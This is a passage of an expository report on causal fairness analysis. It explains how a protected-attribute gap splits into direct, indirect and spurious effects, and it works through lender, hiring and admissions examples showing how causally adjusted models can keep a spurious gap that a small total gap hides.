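# Spurious effects in causally fair models: how they survive, how a small total gap hides them, and how to remove them

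## Group gaps, causal diagrams and the three sources of a gap

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a "high-risk" label, affect different groups of people. Researchers in causal fairness, a branch of this field, ask what caused a difference between groups. Suppose a lender's model gives women lower scores than men. The model may use sex as an input. It may use something that sex has influenced, such as occupation. Or the women in the data may be younger, and the model may give older applicants higher scores. A gap that comes from age in this way is a spurious effect, meaning that sex and score are associated because of a background trait rather than because sex affects the score.

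An engineer can remove every influence of sex on the scores and still find the age gap. Whether that gap is unfair depends on the trait and on what the score is for. Before anyone can ask that question, they need a way to measure the gap and split it by source.

### The total gap

Write X for the protected attribute, meaning the group membership under study, with two values x0 and x1. Write Y for the outcome or the score. The total variation, TV for short, is the difference between two averages:

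$$TV = E(Y \mid x_1) - E(Y \mid x_0)$$

Here E(Y | x1) is the mean of Y among people who in fact belong to group x1. If Y is a yes-or-no decision, the mean is just a rate, and TV is a difference in rates. A TV of zero is the criterion that the fairness literature calls demographic parity. (Probability theorists use "total variation" for a distance between distributions, which is never negative. The TV of causal fairness can have either sign.)

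TV measures the size of a gap but doesn't identify its source. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, illustrate this with admissions records from the University of California, Berkeley, where men's admission rate was 14 percentage points higher than women's. They describe two toy universities that would both produce this gap. At the first, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments, which admit 80% of applicants, and the rest apply to arts departments, which admit 10%. Sex plays no part in the admission decision, but the gap is still (0.7 − 0.5) × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.14. The second university ignores department and raises every man's chance of admission by 14 percentage points. A court that had only the two admission rates could not tell these universities apart, however many applicants the rates covered. Records of who applied where would distinguish them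 in this toy case, but only because the court would then have a view about how sex, department and admission are related.

### Models, interventions and counterfactuals

A structural causal model is a formal way of writing down such a view. It has one equation for each observed variable and a probability distribution over unobserved background factors. Each equation gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and some of the background factors. Plečko and Bareinboim suggest picturing this as drawing a person (a full set of background factors) from the population, then computing each of that person's variables from the equations in causal order. A causal diagram keeps only the model's structure, with an arrow from one variable to another if the first may appear in the second's equation.

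To "set X to x" means replacing the equation for X with the constant x and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This is usually written do(X = x), and Y_x is the value of Y in the altered model. Setting X differs from observing it. The observed mean E(Y | x1) averages over the members of x1, with whatever ages and histories go with membership, while E(Y_{x1}) averages over the whole population after X is set to x1, with each person keeping their own age.

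A counterfactual combines the two. E(Y_{x1} | x0) is the average outcome that members of group x0 would have had if their X had been x1. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, describe the computation in three steps: infer people's background factors from what is known about them, alter the model, then recompute Y. One can also nest counterfactuals. If X influences W, then Y_{x1, W_{x0}} is the outcome with X set to x1 while W stays at the value it would have had under x0. No one can observe this quantity directly, but it makes it possible to separate the direct influence of X on Y from the influence that travels through W.

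An obvious objection is that nobody can set a person's race or sex. Plečko and Bareinboim concede in a footnote that no one intends or believes in such an intervention, but reply that the quantity still has a definite meaning once someone has specified a model. That seems right, but the quantity is defined only relative to a diagram, and it remains open whether the diagram is a decent picture of how race or sex works.

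### The standard fairness model

Drawing a full diagram for dozens of variables is hard, and people will disagree about many of the arrows. The standard fairness model is a template that asks for less. The analyst sorts every variable into one of four boxes:

- X, the protected attribute.
- Z, the confounders: background traits that X does not cause, that are associated with X and that influence the outcome.
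- W, the mediators: traits that X influences and that in turn influence the outcome.
- Y, the outcome or score.

Arrows run from X to W and Y, from Z to W and Y, and from W to Y. A dashed two-headed arrow between X and Z stands for an association that the model does not explain. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used a tool called COMPAS to predict reoffending. In their analysis of it, Plečko and Bareinboim put race in X, age and gender in Z, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge in W. COMPAS labelled non-white people high-risk 9 percentage points more often than white people, and each of the three kinds of route could account for part of this gap.

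The template makes no assumptions about how the variables within Z, or within W, relate to each other. Missing arrows express all its assumptions. There is no arrow from X to Z, and the boxes share no hidden common causes apart from whatever links X with Z.

These assumptions can decide the result. Berarducci and colleagues analysed the Adult census data twice to measure how much more likely women were than men to have an income of $50,000 or less. With education as the confounder and weekly hours as the mediator, the gap was about 19 points, about 16 of them from the direct effect of gender. When they instead used relationship status and native country as confounders, and hours and occupation as mediators, the spurious effect accounted for 97% of a 17-point gap, nearly all of it through relationship status. But "relationship" in that dataset takes values such as husband and wife, so it is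 hard to defend as a trait that sex does not influence. Education is also a doubtful confounder; Plečko and Bareinboim give it as an example of a mediator. A large spurious share may therefore reflect only a misclassified variable.

### Splitting the gap into D, I and S

*Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2017) introduced the three effects that most later work uses. The simplest way to understand them is to start with one group's average and change one thing at a time until you reach the other group's average.

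We start with the members of x0, whose mean Y is E(Y | x0). We first change their X to x1 along the direct arrow to Y only, holding W where it was. The resulting change in the mean is the direct contribution, D. We then let W respond to the new X as well, and the further change is the indirect contribution, I. The people are still the members of x0, with their own ages and backgrounds. Finally, we replace them with the actual members of x1, whose X is already x1. This last change in the mean is the spurious contribution, S.

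$$D = E(Y_{x_1, W_{x_0}} \mid x_0) - E(Y \mid x_0)$$

$$I = E(Y_{x_1} \mid x_0) - E(Y_{x_1, W_{x_0}} \mid x_0)$$

$$S = E(Y \mid x_1) - E(Y_{x_1} \mid x_0)$$

Adding the three lines cancels the middle terms and leaves E(Y | x1) − E(Y | x0), so TV = D + I + S. This holds without any assumption about the shape of the equations.

Zhang and Bareinboim write the formula differently, as TV = DE − IE − SE, and *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) restates it for means in the same form. The indirect and spurious effects are subtracted because they are measured from x1 to x0, while the direct effect is measured from x0 to x1. Therefore D = DE, I = −IE and S = −SE. The rest of this report converts published values to D, I and S, so their signs may differ from those in the original papers.

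S is the gap that remains between the two observed groups when X is set to the same value, x1, for everyone. *Causal Fairness Analysis of ADHD Status and High School STEM Outcomes* (2026) interprets this gap as a result of pupils' different backgrounds. If diagnosis rates vary with family income and status, and these also affect school results, then pupils with and without a diagnosis would get different results even under identical treatment.

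Zhang and Bareinboim give an example in which the whole gap is spurious (S). A company hires on education alone, in an imagined society where more education makes people less religious. In 5,000 simulated applications, the company hired every non-believer and no believers, so the total gap was −1 with believers as x1. The estimated total effect of religion, which compares everyone set to believer with everyone set to non-believer, was −0.014, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

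A total effect does not include a spurious gap, because setting X cuts any links between X and its background. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) concludes that an analysis of what a treatment does therefore has no spurious part, and that one arises only if the question changes to a comparison of observed groups.

### From counterfactuals to ordinary data

The definitions contain quantities that nobody can observe, but under the standard fairness model all three contributions follow from ordinary records. For S the argument is short. Take people with the same background z. Among them, no association between X and Y remains except what X causes. So members of x0 with background z, had their X been x1, would have averaged what members of x1 with background z do average, which is E(Y | x1, z). Weight this by how common each background is in x0 and the result is E(Y_{x1} | x0). Weight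 it by how common each background is in x1 and the result is the actual mean of x1. Write μ1(z) for E(Y | x1, z), and q1(z) and q0(z) for the shares of x1 and x0 that have background z. Subtracting E(Y_{x1} | x0) from the mean of x1 gives

$$S = \sum_z \mu_1(z)\,[q_1(z) - q_0(z)]$$

S is therefore zero if the groups have the same mix of backgrounds, or if background makes no difference to the outcome in x1. It can also be zero by coincidence, if the contributions of several traits cancel out.

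The formulas for D and I also need the mediators. Write μ1(z, w) and μ0(z, w) for the mean of Y among members of x1 and x0 who have background z and mediators w. Among the members of each group with background z, let r1(w | z) and r0(w | z) be the shares with mediators w. In signed form, the formulas are

$$D = \sum_{z,w} [\mu_1(z, w) - \mu_0(z, w)]\,r_0(w \mid z)\,q_0(z)$$

$$I = \sum_{z,w} \mu_1(z, w)\,[r_1(w \mid z) - r_0(w \mid z)]\,q_0(z)$$

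S includes any influence of Z that reaches Y through W, because E(Y | x1, z) averages over the mediators. If older people hold steadier jobs, and steady jobs raise the score, that part of the age difference belongs to S even though it passes through a mediator. It does not belong to I, which counts only changes in W that X causes.

### A lender's score, worked through

Here is a small example with all the numbers visible. A lender computes

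$$Y = 0.2 + 0.4W + 0.3Z$$

where W is 1 for applicants with a stable job and Z is 1 for applicants over 40. Group membership X influences who has a stable job, and it does not influence age. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that within each group stable jobs are equally common among older and younger people.

| | Group x0 | Group x1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a stable job, P(W=1) | 0.7 | 0.4 |
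| Share over 40, P(Z=1) | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The average for x0 is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.2 + 0.28 + 0.09 = 0.57. The average for x1 is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.2 + 0.16 + 0.21 = 0.57. So TV = 0, and anyone who compares the two averages will conclude that the lender treats the groups alike.

Now take the walk from x0 to x1.

| Stage | Stable job | Over 40 | Mean score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
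| Members of x0 as they are | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.57 | |
| X set to x1 on the direct arrow only | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.57 | D = 0 |
| Jobs respond to X as well | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.45 | I = −0.12 |
| Actual members of x1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.57 | S = +0.12 |

D is zero because X does not appear in the formula for the score. I is 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.7) = −0.12, which means members of x1 lose 12 points out of 100 because group membership has left some of them without stable jobs.

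For S, use the formula. In group x1 the average score of people aged 40 or under is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.36, and that of people over 40 is 0.36 + 0.3 = 0.66. The share of younger people is 0.3 in x1 and 0.7 in x0, a difference of −0.4, and the share of older people differs by +0.4. Hence

$$S = 0.36 \times (-0.4) + 0.66 \times 0.4 = -0.144 + 0.264 = +0.12$$

The group is older and the score rises with age, which happens to offset exactly what the group loses through jobs. Cancellation like this is one of several ways a small total gap can hide an effect.

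The exact tie is artificial, but effects with opposite signs also occur in real data. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (2025) decomposes the difference in intensive-care deaths between minority and majority patients into spurious, indirect and direct parts. Minority patients were younger on admission, by an average of 13.6 years in the Australian data and 6.3 in the American, and the spurious part favoured them in both countries. The direct part also favoured them, while the indirect part worked against them. In a related analysis of Australian and New Zealand patients, *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026) reports a near-zero TV despite substantial effects in opposite directions.

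### Other signs, other weights

Two papers may use "spurious effect" for different quantities. In the lender example, the backward effect in Zhang and Bareinboim's formula is −0.12. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) defines the effect forwards, with everyone's X set to x0 instead of x1, which gives +0.12. Berarducci and colleagues define it as TV minus the total effect, which also gives 0 − (−0.12) = +0.12. The sizes agree only because age adds the same 0.3 to everyone's score in this example.

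The two weightings give different values of S when the effect of age differs between the groups. Suppose being over 40 still adds 0.3 in group x0 but subtracts 0.1 in group x1. Weighted by the outcomes of x1, as in the formula above, S is −0.1 × 0.4 = −0.04. Weighted by the outcomes of x0, it is 0.3 × 0.4 = +0.12. The ages and the total gap are the same in both calculations, but the spurious part changes sign and the direct part makes up the difference.

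Economists have known this problem for decades from the Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition, which they use on wage gaps. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) describes the linear version, which splits a gap into a "structure" effect from differences in the intercept and slopes and a "composition" effect from differences in the groups' average traits, weighted by a reference set of slopes. The reference can be either group's slopes, their average or a pooled estimate. S closely resembles a composition effect for the background traits alone, with x1 as the reference. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) warns that the choice of reference group can reverse the conclusions of these decompositions.

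The choice of reference mostly stops mattering for a causally adjusted model, meaning one that engineers have altered so that D and I should be zero. If X has no influence left at any value of Z, then E(Y | x1, z) and E(Y | x0, z) are equal, and either can supply the weights. If the adjustment was only partial, or only made the direct and indirect effects cancel on average, the choice still matters and an analyst should try both references.

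### The other meaning of "spurious"

In machine learning, "spurious" usually means something else. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, start from the statistician's sense, a correlation that comes from chance or from a third variable, and find that very few of the machine-learning papers they coded rely on a formal causal definition. Machine-learning researchers mostly worry about shortcut features, which are inputs that predict the answer in the training data without causing it and may stop predicting it elsewhere. An image classifier learns to associate cows with grass and camels with sand, and then mislabels a cow in the desert. A pneumonia detector learns to spot the metal token that technicians place on the patient, because the token's position differs between hospitals. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*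 (2024) reserves "shortcut" for cases where a model bases its decision on such a correlation, and *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) points out that race or gender can itself be the shortcut. In causal fairness, by contrast, "spurious" describes the link between X and Y, and the trait behind that link may be a real cause of Y. If people over 40 repay more reliably because of their age, then age is not a shortcut in the lender's score, but S is still +0.12.

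## Why a causally adjusted model can keep a spurious gap

Suppose the lender decides that group membership should no longer lower anyone's score through unstable jobs. An engineer changes the model so that I goes from −0.12 to zero. D was already zero. Age stays in the formula and x1 is still the older group, so S stays at +0.12 and is now the whole gap between the groups.

The engineer has done what the lender wanted. The usual causal adjustments act on what the protected attribute X causes, and X does not cause age. *Fair Enough?* (2023), an overview of fairness requirements, places direct and indirect effects causally after X and spurious effects before it.

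### Two meanings of "adjusting for age"

Part of the confusion comes from the word "adjust". When statisticians adjust for age, they compare people of the same age and then average the comparisons. They do this to measure an effect. For the total effect of X, meaning the average change if everyone's X went from x0 to x1, the formula under the standard fairness model is

$$TE = \sum_z [E(Y \mid x_1, z) - E(Y \mid x_0, z)]\,P(z)$$

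Plečko and Bareinboim's derivation is like the one for S, except that the weights are each background's share of the whole population. Setting X does not change these shares because X does not cause Z.

The raw gap in the lender's original scores was 0, but within each age group, members of x1 averaged 0.12 lower than members of x0 (0.36 against 0.48 for younger members, and 0.66 against 0.78 for older members). The total effect is therefore −0.12. Adjusting for age corrects the estimate but does not change the scores, so an applicant over 40 still gets the extra 0.3.

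To remove age's influence from the scores, the engineer would have to do something different, such as dropping age from the model or altering the recorded ages until both groups had the same age profile. The phrase "adjusted for age" in an audit does not mean that the lender has done this.

### Counterfactual fairness

Much of the work on causal adjustment starts from a definition by Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A model is counterfactually fair if, for a person with a given group and given traits, the distribution of scores would be the same had the person's X been different:

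$$P(Y_{x} = y \mid x, z, w) = P(Y_{x'} = y \mid x, z, w)$$

for every score y and every other group x′.

Any score meets this definition if it uses only traits that X does not cause. Setting X to another value changes only X and the variables it causes, directly or indirectly. Z is not one of them, so Z stays the same, and so does any function of Z. The lender could score people on age alone, with Y = 0.2 + 0.3Z, and be counterfactually fair with a gap of 0.12. Doubling the weight on age would double the gap to 0.24, and the model would still meet the definition.

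A counterfactually fair model can use mediators too, if it first removes what X contributed to them. Kusner and colleagues describe a car insurer. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also like red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so pricing on colour alone would overcharge members of that race. If the insurer instead fits a linear regression on both colour and race, the race term subtracts race's contribution to colour, and what is left tracks aggressiveness. The resulting prices are also equal on average across races, because the example has no confounder. If one race were younger on average and young drivers were more aggressive, the prices would still be counterfactually fair but would differ by race.

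If a counterfactually fair model gives two groups different average scores, the entire difference is spurious. Averaging the equation in the definition over the members of x0 gives E(Y_{x1} | x0) = E(Y | x0). The difference between these two quantities is D + I, so D + I = 0 and TV = S.

D and I need not each be zero. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a company where women perform one unit better than men, and a biased executive adds one unit to men's salaries. Each employee would earn the same if their sex were different, even though D is +1 and I is −1 (with men as x1). In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original paper, objects that the definition was intended for predictors, not existing salaries, and that a fair predictor may well use X to subtract X's influence on other traits, as the insurer does. This dispute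 is about D and I, and neither reading limits S.

Kusner and colleagues noticed that a model could use causes of the protected attribute. If this seems wrong, they wrote, the problem is the chosen list of protected attributes, and someone who protects race should probably protect the mother's race as well. Plečko and Bareinboim read this as a requirement that rules out spurious effects by construction, and thought it far too stringent. Silva replies that it was never a requirement and accepts blame for a confusing paragraph. Whichever reading is correct, extending the list helps a lender only if an analyst can identify and measure whatever links X to Z. In the COMPAS data, race is associated with both age and sex (p < 0.001 for each), but the dataset does not record what might explain either association.

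### Path-specific fairness

Counterfactual fairness treats all of X's influence as unfair. Under path-specific fairness, an analyst instead sorts the routes from X to the score into acceptable and discriminatory ones, and requires only the effect along the discriminatory routes to be zero. Which routes are acceptable can depend on the task. Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, suggest that an athletics programme might not want to favour men for their strength, while an employer hiring for physical work might accept strength as a criterion.

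These routes are directed paths, on which every arrow points away from X and towards the score. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* describes Chiappa's influential version in terms of such paths. The route from X through jobs to the score is a directed path. A dashed two-headed arrow links X and age, so the route through age is not a directed path, and an analyst can block every directed path and still leave the route through age open. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) list the spurious effect separately. Their "causal statistical parity" requires the direct, indirect and spurious effects all to be zero, and they note that an analyst may relax any of these three requirements.

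If the lender accepts stable jobs as a fair criterion, it blocks nothing and the total gap stays at 0. If it rejects them, the total gap becomes 0.12. So a decision only about jobs determines whether the age gap shows up in the averages.

### Replacing mediators with fairadapt

Plečko and Meinshausen also wrote a program, fairadapt, that carries out this kind of adjustment on the data before training. It sets X to x0 for everyone. Then it goes through the traits that X influences, in causal order, and replaces each one with the value the person would have had under x0. (It can skip traits that the analyst considers acceptable.)

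To choose the new value, fairadapt keeps the person's rank. With men as x0, a woman with more education than 60% of women receives the education of a man with more education than 60% of men. The program then finds her salary rank among women with her actual education and assigns her the salary at the same rank among men with her new education.

A yes-or-no trait has too few values for this, so the program adjusts it at random. In the lender's data, 60% of x1 lack a stable job, against 30% of x0. Members of x1 with stable jobs keep them. Each member without one stays without one with probability 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and otherwise counts as having a stable job. The share with stable jobs in x1 becomes 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, the same as in x0. Nobody's age changes, because the program adjusts only traits that X causes.

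Plečko and Meinshausen acknowledge that no one can check whether a particular person would have kept their rank, but they show that a weaker guarantee holds even if that assumption is false: the overall distribution of scores is the same whichever value X is set to. They then prove that this guarantee is equivalent to demographic parity, provided that X is a root of the causal diagram (nothing in the diagram causes it) and there is no hidden confounding. Under those conditions, setting X to x1 gives the same distribution of scores as observing X = x1. In the lender's case the two distributions differ, because the observed members of x1 are older than the population as a whole. The group averages therefore still differ even though the guarantee about setting X holds.

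The choice of training labels can also change the size of the gap. Plečko and Meinshausen warn against adapting the traits while keeping the original outcomes as labels. Those labels still contain the effect of X, and the model can recover some of it from any trait that remains associated with X. In their example, the trait is a mediator that the analyst chose to keep, and the model gives it a non-zero weight although it has no causal effect on the outcome.

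A confounder can have the same effect. Suppose the lender's groups are equally large and the engineer trains the new model to predict the old scores. Members of x1 make up 70% of the older applicants and 30% of the younger ones, so their old loss of 0.12 lowers the older average by 0.084 and the younger average by 0.036. The new model will therefore give age an average weight of 0.252 instead of 0.3, and the spurious gap will be about 0.10. If x1 had gained through jobs instead, age would have received too much weight. Plečko and Meinshausen remedy this by adapting the outcomes along with the traits.

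### Equal scores at each age, unequal averages

Okanović and colleagues use fairadapt inside a system for generating text, and their Theorem 1 states what the substitution achieves when X and Z may be associated. Write Ỹ for the score after substitution. Every equation downstream of X now receives x0, along with the person's own Z and own background factors, so Ỹ is simply Y_{x0}. Hence

$$P(\tilde{Y} = y \mid x, z) = P(Y_{x_0} = y \mid x, z) = P(Y_{x_0} = y \mid z) = P(Y = y \mid x_0, z)$$

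The second equality uses the assumption that X shares no hidden causes with the mediators or the outcome except through its link with Z. Among people with the same z, the score someone would get under x0 is then independent of their actual group. The third equality applies this to the members of x0, whose score under x0 is their actual score. The right-hand side no longer contains x, so people with the same background z get the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to.

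To compare whole groups, average over the backgrounds found in each:

$$E(\tilde{Y} \mid x_1) - E(\tilde{Y} \mid x_0) = \sum_z E(Y \mid x_0, z)\,[P(z \mid x_1) - P(z \mid x_0)]$$

This is the formula for S, with x0's outcomes as the weights. S is zero if X and Z are independent, the condition the theorem adds to extend its guarantee from people with the same background to the population. Independence is sufficient but not necessary for equal averages, since S can be zero for other reasons.

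For the lender, the numbers after substitution are:

| | Group x0 | Group x1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, aged 40 or under | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Mean score, over 40 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Share over 40 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Mean score, whole group | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The repair raised the total gap from 0 to 0.12 by removing the −0.12 that had offset S, which was 0.12 both before and after. A lender that monitors only the total gap would conclude that the repair had made the model unfair. Choosing x1 as the baseline would leave the same gap, because everyone would then have x1's job prospects and the group means would be 0.45 and 0.57.

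The second half of the theorem is about predicting X from the other variables. Once z is known, the adjusted score adds no information about a person's group. For example, the lender's top score of 0.9 requires a stable job and an age over 40. It goes to 49% of x1 and 21% of x0, so if the groups are equally large, 70% of the people with that score belong to x1. The same percentage of everyone over 40 belongs to x1, so the score reveals exactly as much about group membership as age does.

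Decisions can be much more unequal than average scores. If the lender approves only applicants who score 0.9, the approval rates are 49% and 21%, a gap of 28 percentage points. If it approves everyone who scores at least 0.6, which is everyone with a stable job, both rates are 70% and the gap is zero.

*Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) gives a more extreme example. Applicants with maths degrees pass a hiring test 51% of the time, and those with statistics degrees 49%. Maths was the degree of 80% of the men and 20% of the women, and the rest studied statistics, so the pass rates of men and women differ by only 1.2 points. A model that must predict "pass" or "fail" with as few errors as possible predicts a pass for every maths graduate and a fail for every statistics graduate. It therefore passes 80% of the men and 20% of the women, a gap of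 60 points. Degree is a mediator in this example, but the paper's theorem applies whenever the best predictor needs a feature that is statistically connected to the protected attribute, including a confounder such as age. For some probabilities and some loss function, that predictor will have a larger gap than the outcomes themselves.

### Does counterfactual fairness amount to equal group rates?

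Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that a counterfactually fair model always gives the groups the same distribution of scores. If so, the adjusted lender could not exist. Their proof starts from the definition and averages it over the members of one group. This gives the distribution of scores conditional on that group, where the scores depend on latent variables (unobserved background factors). They then drop the conditioning, arguing that latent variables are independent of the protected attribute, and conclude that the groups' distributions are equal.

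The conclusion depends on that independence assumption. It means nothing links X to the factors behind Z, whereas the dashed arrow in the standard fairness model allows such a link. Rosenblatt and Witter defend the assumption by observing that no causal model they know of has an arrow into the protected attribute, and by arguing that a person's latent merits should not depend on race, gender or age. The second argument is about what merit ought to be like, so it can't establish that the two groups of loan applicants have the same ages.

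Silva draws a diagram with traits that precede the protected attribute and points out that counterfactual fairness then no longer implies equal distributions. The lender's adjusted score, for example, is counterfactually fair but has a gap of 0.12. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) states that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in models without confounding, and it seems right to include that condition.

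The original paper gives some grounds for the stronger reading. Kusner and colleagues say that one would expect demographic attributes to be unconfounded. Their main example predicts first-year grades at law school. They treat every observed trait as influenced by race and sex, and predict from a latent "knowledge" that they assume is independent of both. Under these assumptions, there can be no spurious gap. Although the assumption sounds reasonable for sex at birth, the men and women in a lender's records may well differ in age, because the records cover only people who applied for loans. Silva agrees that this kind of selection is an extremely important part of modelling.

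Rosenblatt and Witter suggest demographic parity as a simple test, because they argue that a model that fails it cannot be counterfactually fair. In a population like the lender's, a model that meets the definition of counterfactual fairness would fail this test.

Rosenblatt and Witter also argue for the converse, that anyone can turn a model with demographic parity into a counterfactually fair one by declaring its output to be the latent variable. X does not affect a score that depends only on this variable. Silva replies that giving a quantity a causal name doesn't make it a cause, and offers a counterexample in which each person's score is the number of standard deviations their test result lies above or below their own group's mean. If the results are normally distributed, both groups get the same distribution of scores. But whether a person would have kept their score as a member of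 the other group depends on how their result under x0 correlates with their result under x1, and nobody observes both. They would keep it if the correlation were 1, but if it were 0, their score in the other group would be unrelated to their actual one. Rosenblatt and Witter say they let the analyst choose the causal model. Their theorem holds on those terms, but it then guarantees little about fairness under the true causal model.

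### FairPFN and the average treatment effect

In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) try to make causal adjustments without a causal diagram. FairPFN is a transformer that takes a table of data with the protected attribute marked and returns predictions meant to be free of that attribute's influence. They trained it on data from about 1.5 million synthetic causal models. For each model, they generated a biased dataset, then removed every arrow leading out of the protected attribute and generated fair outcomes from the altered model. FairPFN learned to predict the fair outcomes from the biased data.

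One measure of success for such a model is the average treatment effect, E(Y_{x1}) − E(Y_{x0}). This is another name for the total effect, so it cannot detect a spurious gap. It is zero for any score that depends only on age, however far apart the groups are. The lender's adjusted model would get a perfect result whether S were 0.12 or 0.24. Robertson and colleagues also define an individual-level error, which compares each person's prediction with the one they would have received in the other group, but it cannot detect a spurious gap either.

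The training data contains no spurious gaps either. Robertson and colleagues made the protected attribute exogenous, meaning that nothing else in the synthetic model causes it or shares a cause with it. They say that they chose this for simplicity, that it leaves out confounders and the spurious effect, and that future versions should relax it. We can only guess how FairPFN handles real data in which the groups differ in age. In its training data, apart from chance, features were associated with the protected attribute only because the attribute influenced them, so FairPFN may treat age as an effect of group membership and remove some of its influence. It may also leave age alone. To find out, someone would have to compute S from its predictions for the actual groups.

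## How a total near zero can hide a spurious effect

If a model like FairPFN removed every influence of the protected attribute, D and I would both be zero, and TV = D + I + S would reduce to TV = S, as it does for the repaired lender. A total of zero would then mean that the average spurious effect was also zero.

Real repairs are approximate, though. Rearranging the equation gives S = TV − (D + I), and therefore

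$$|S| \le |TV| + |D + I|$$

If the total gap is 1 percentage point and the repair left at most 2 points of direct and indirect effect combined (D + I), the spurious effect (S) is at most 3 points. Without a bound on D + I, a small total gap does not limit S.

So a small total can hide a spurious effect if some direct or indirect contribution remains and offsets it. S itself can also be near zero because two background traits push in opposite directions, in which case the total hides what each trait does. (Sampling noise is a further reason not to trust a small total.)

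When a system has several linked outputs, an analyst has to check what could offset the spurious effect S for each output separately. Okanović and colleagues describe a language model that takes an applicant's sex and age and generates their education, employment and salary, in that order. Only a direct effect could offset a spurious effect on education, because no earlier output can carry the influence of sex to it. For salary, an indirect effect could also offset S, since education and employment are both mediators.

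### An age gap that a better test result offsets

Plečko and Bareinboim describe a startup that hires accountants on a test score alone. X is sex, with women as x1, Z is age and W is the test score. Their model is

$$Z = -X + U_Z, \qquad W = X + Z + U_W, \qquad P(\text{hired}) = \frac{e^W}{1 + e^W}$$

where U_Z and U_W are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and half the candidates are women. The units are arbitrary, so a negative age just means a younger candidate. At any given age, women score one unit higher than men. But women tend to leave the profession early, so the women who apply are one unit younger on average, and each unit of age is worth one unit on the test. Substituting the first equation into the second gives W = U_Z + U_W for both sexes. Men and women have identical distributions of test scores, and the company hires 72.4% of each.

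The decomposition of this zero gap starts with the men's hiring rate of 72.4%. The hiring rule doesn't use sex, so D = 0. If the men's test scores responded to sex as women's do, every score would rise by one unit and the company would hire 87.4% of the men, so I = +0.150. Replacing these men with the actual women brings the rate back to 72.4%, so S = −0.150. The effect of sex on test scores therefore raises women's hiring rate by 15 percentage points, which is offset by a 15-point reduction because the women are younger.

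Plečko and Bareinboim print 14 points for each effect, with signs that would make the indirect contribution negative and the spurious one positive. The numbers here come from their equations instead, and the signs used here fit their description of the women as better at the job but younger.

The company would pass other checks too. Suppose an outside authority requires similar candidates to have similar chances of being hired, and measures similarity by test score. Two candidates' chances never differ by more than a quarter of the difference in their test scores, so the company meets this requirement. If the authority then compared the two groups' test scores, it would find no difference either. It would have to look at age to find the effects.

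Even then, it could not estimate them from this company's records alone. In the model, women's ages run from −1 to 0 and men's from 0 to 1, so every woman is younger than every man. The formula for S uses the hiring rate of women at men's ages, but the records contain no such women. The 15 points therefore depend on the assumption that the equations hold for women at those ages too. In most real datasets, the groups' ages would overlap.

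Suppose the company decides that women should not benefit from their advantage on the test, and scores everyone as if they were men. It would then hire 72.4% of the men and 50% of the women, a gap of 22 points. If it scored everyone as if they were women, it would hire 87.4% of the men and 72.4% of the women, a gap of 15 points. The lender's repair gave a gap of 0.12 with either baseline because age added a fixed amount to the score. Here the hiring curve flattens at high test scores, so the same age difference matters less when everyone scores well.

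The total gap is zero whether women leave accounting because they prefer another profession or because adverse conditions drive them out. Plečko and Bareinboim think the original cancellation might be acceptable in the first case and unfair in the second.

### Twenty points at every age, zero on average

A direct effect can offset S as well, and it may itself be hard to see. In a lecture on their framework, Plečko and Bareinboim describe another startup, whose chance of hiring someone depends on sex, age and whether the person has a doctorate. Their equations give these rates:

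| | Women (x0) | Men (x1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hired, aged 40 or under | 5% | 25% |
| Hired, over 40 | 25% | 5% |
| Share over 40 | 41% | 59% |
| Hired, whole group | 13% | 13% |

The company favours younger men and older women, by 20 points each. Half of all candidates are over 40, so the average direct effect over the whole population is exactly zero, as the lecture shows. But D is about +3.5 points, because it uses the ages of the women, who are younger. Sex doesn't influence who has a doctorate, so I = 0. The total gap is zero, so S must be about −3.5 points.

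An auditor would miss even this if they used Plečko and Bareinboim's version of the decomposition that averages over the whole population. Its spurious part is the difference between two terms, one for each sex. Each term is the hiring rate if everyone were set to that sex, minus the rate among its actual members. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) calls such a term an experimental spurious effect. Here both terms are 15% minus about 13.3%, so their difference is zero. The total and its direct, indirect and spurious parts are all zero, even though sex changes everyone's chances by 20 points in this company.

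TV = S holds only if D + I = 0 under the weights that define D and I. An average treatment effect of zero doesn't guarantee this, because it uses different weights. It's safer to check that X has no effect at any value of Z, since D + I is then zero under any weights.

### When a fairness rule creates the cancellation

The total gap at the two startups was zero by coincidence, but a company can also make it zero on purpose by requiring its model to give both groups the same average prediction.

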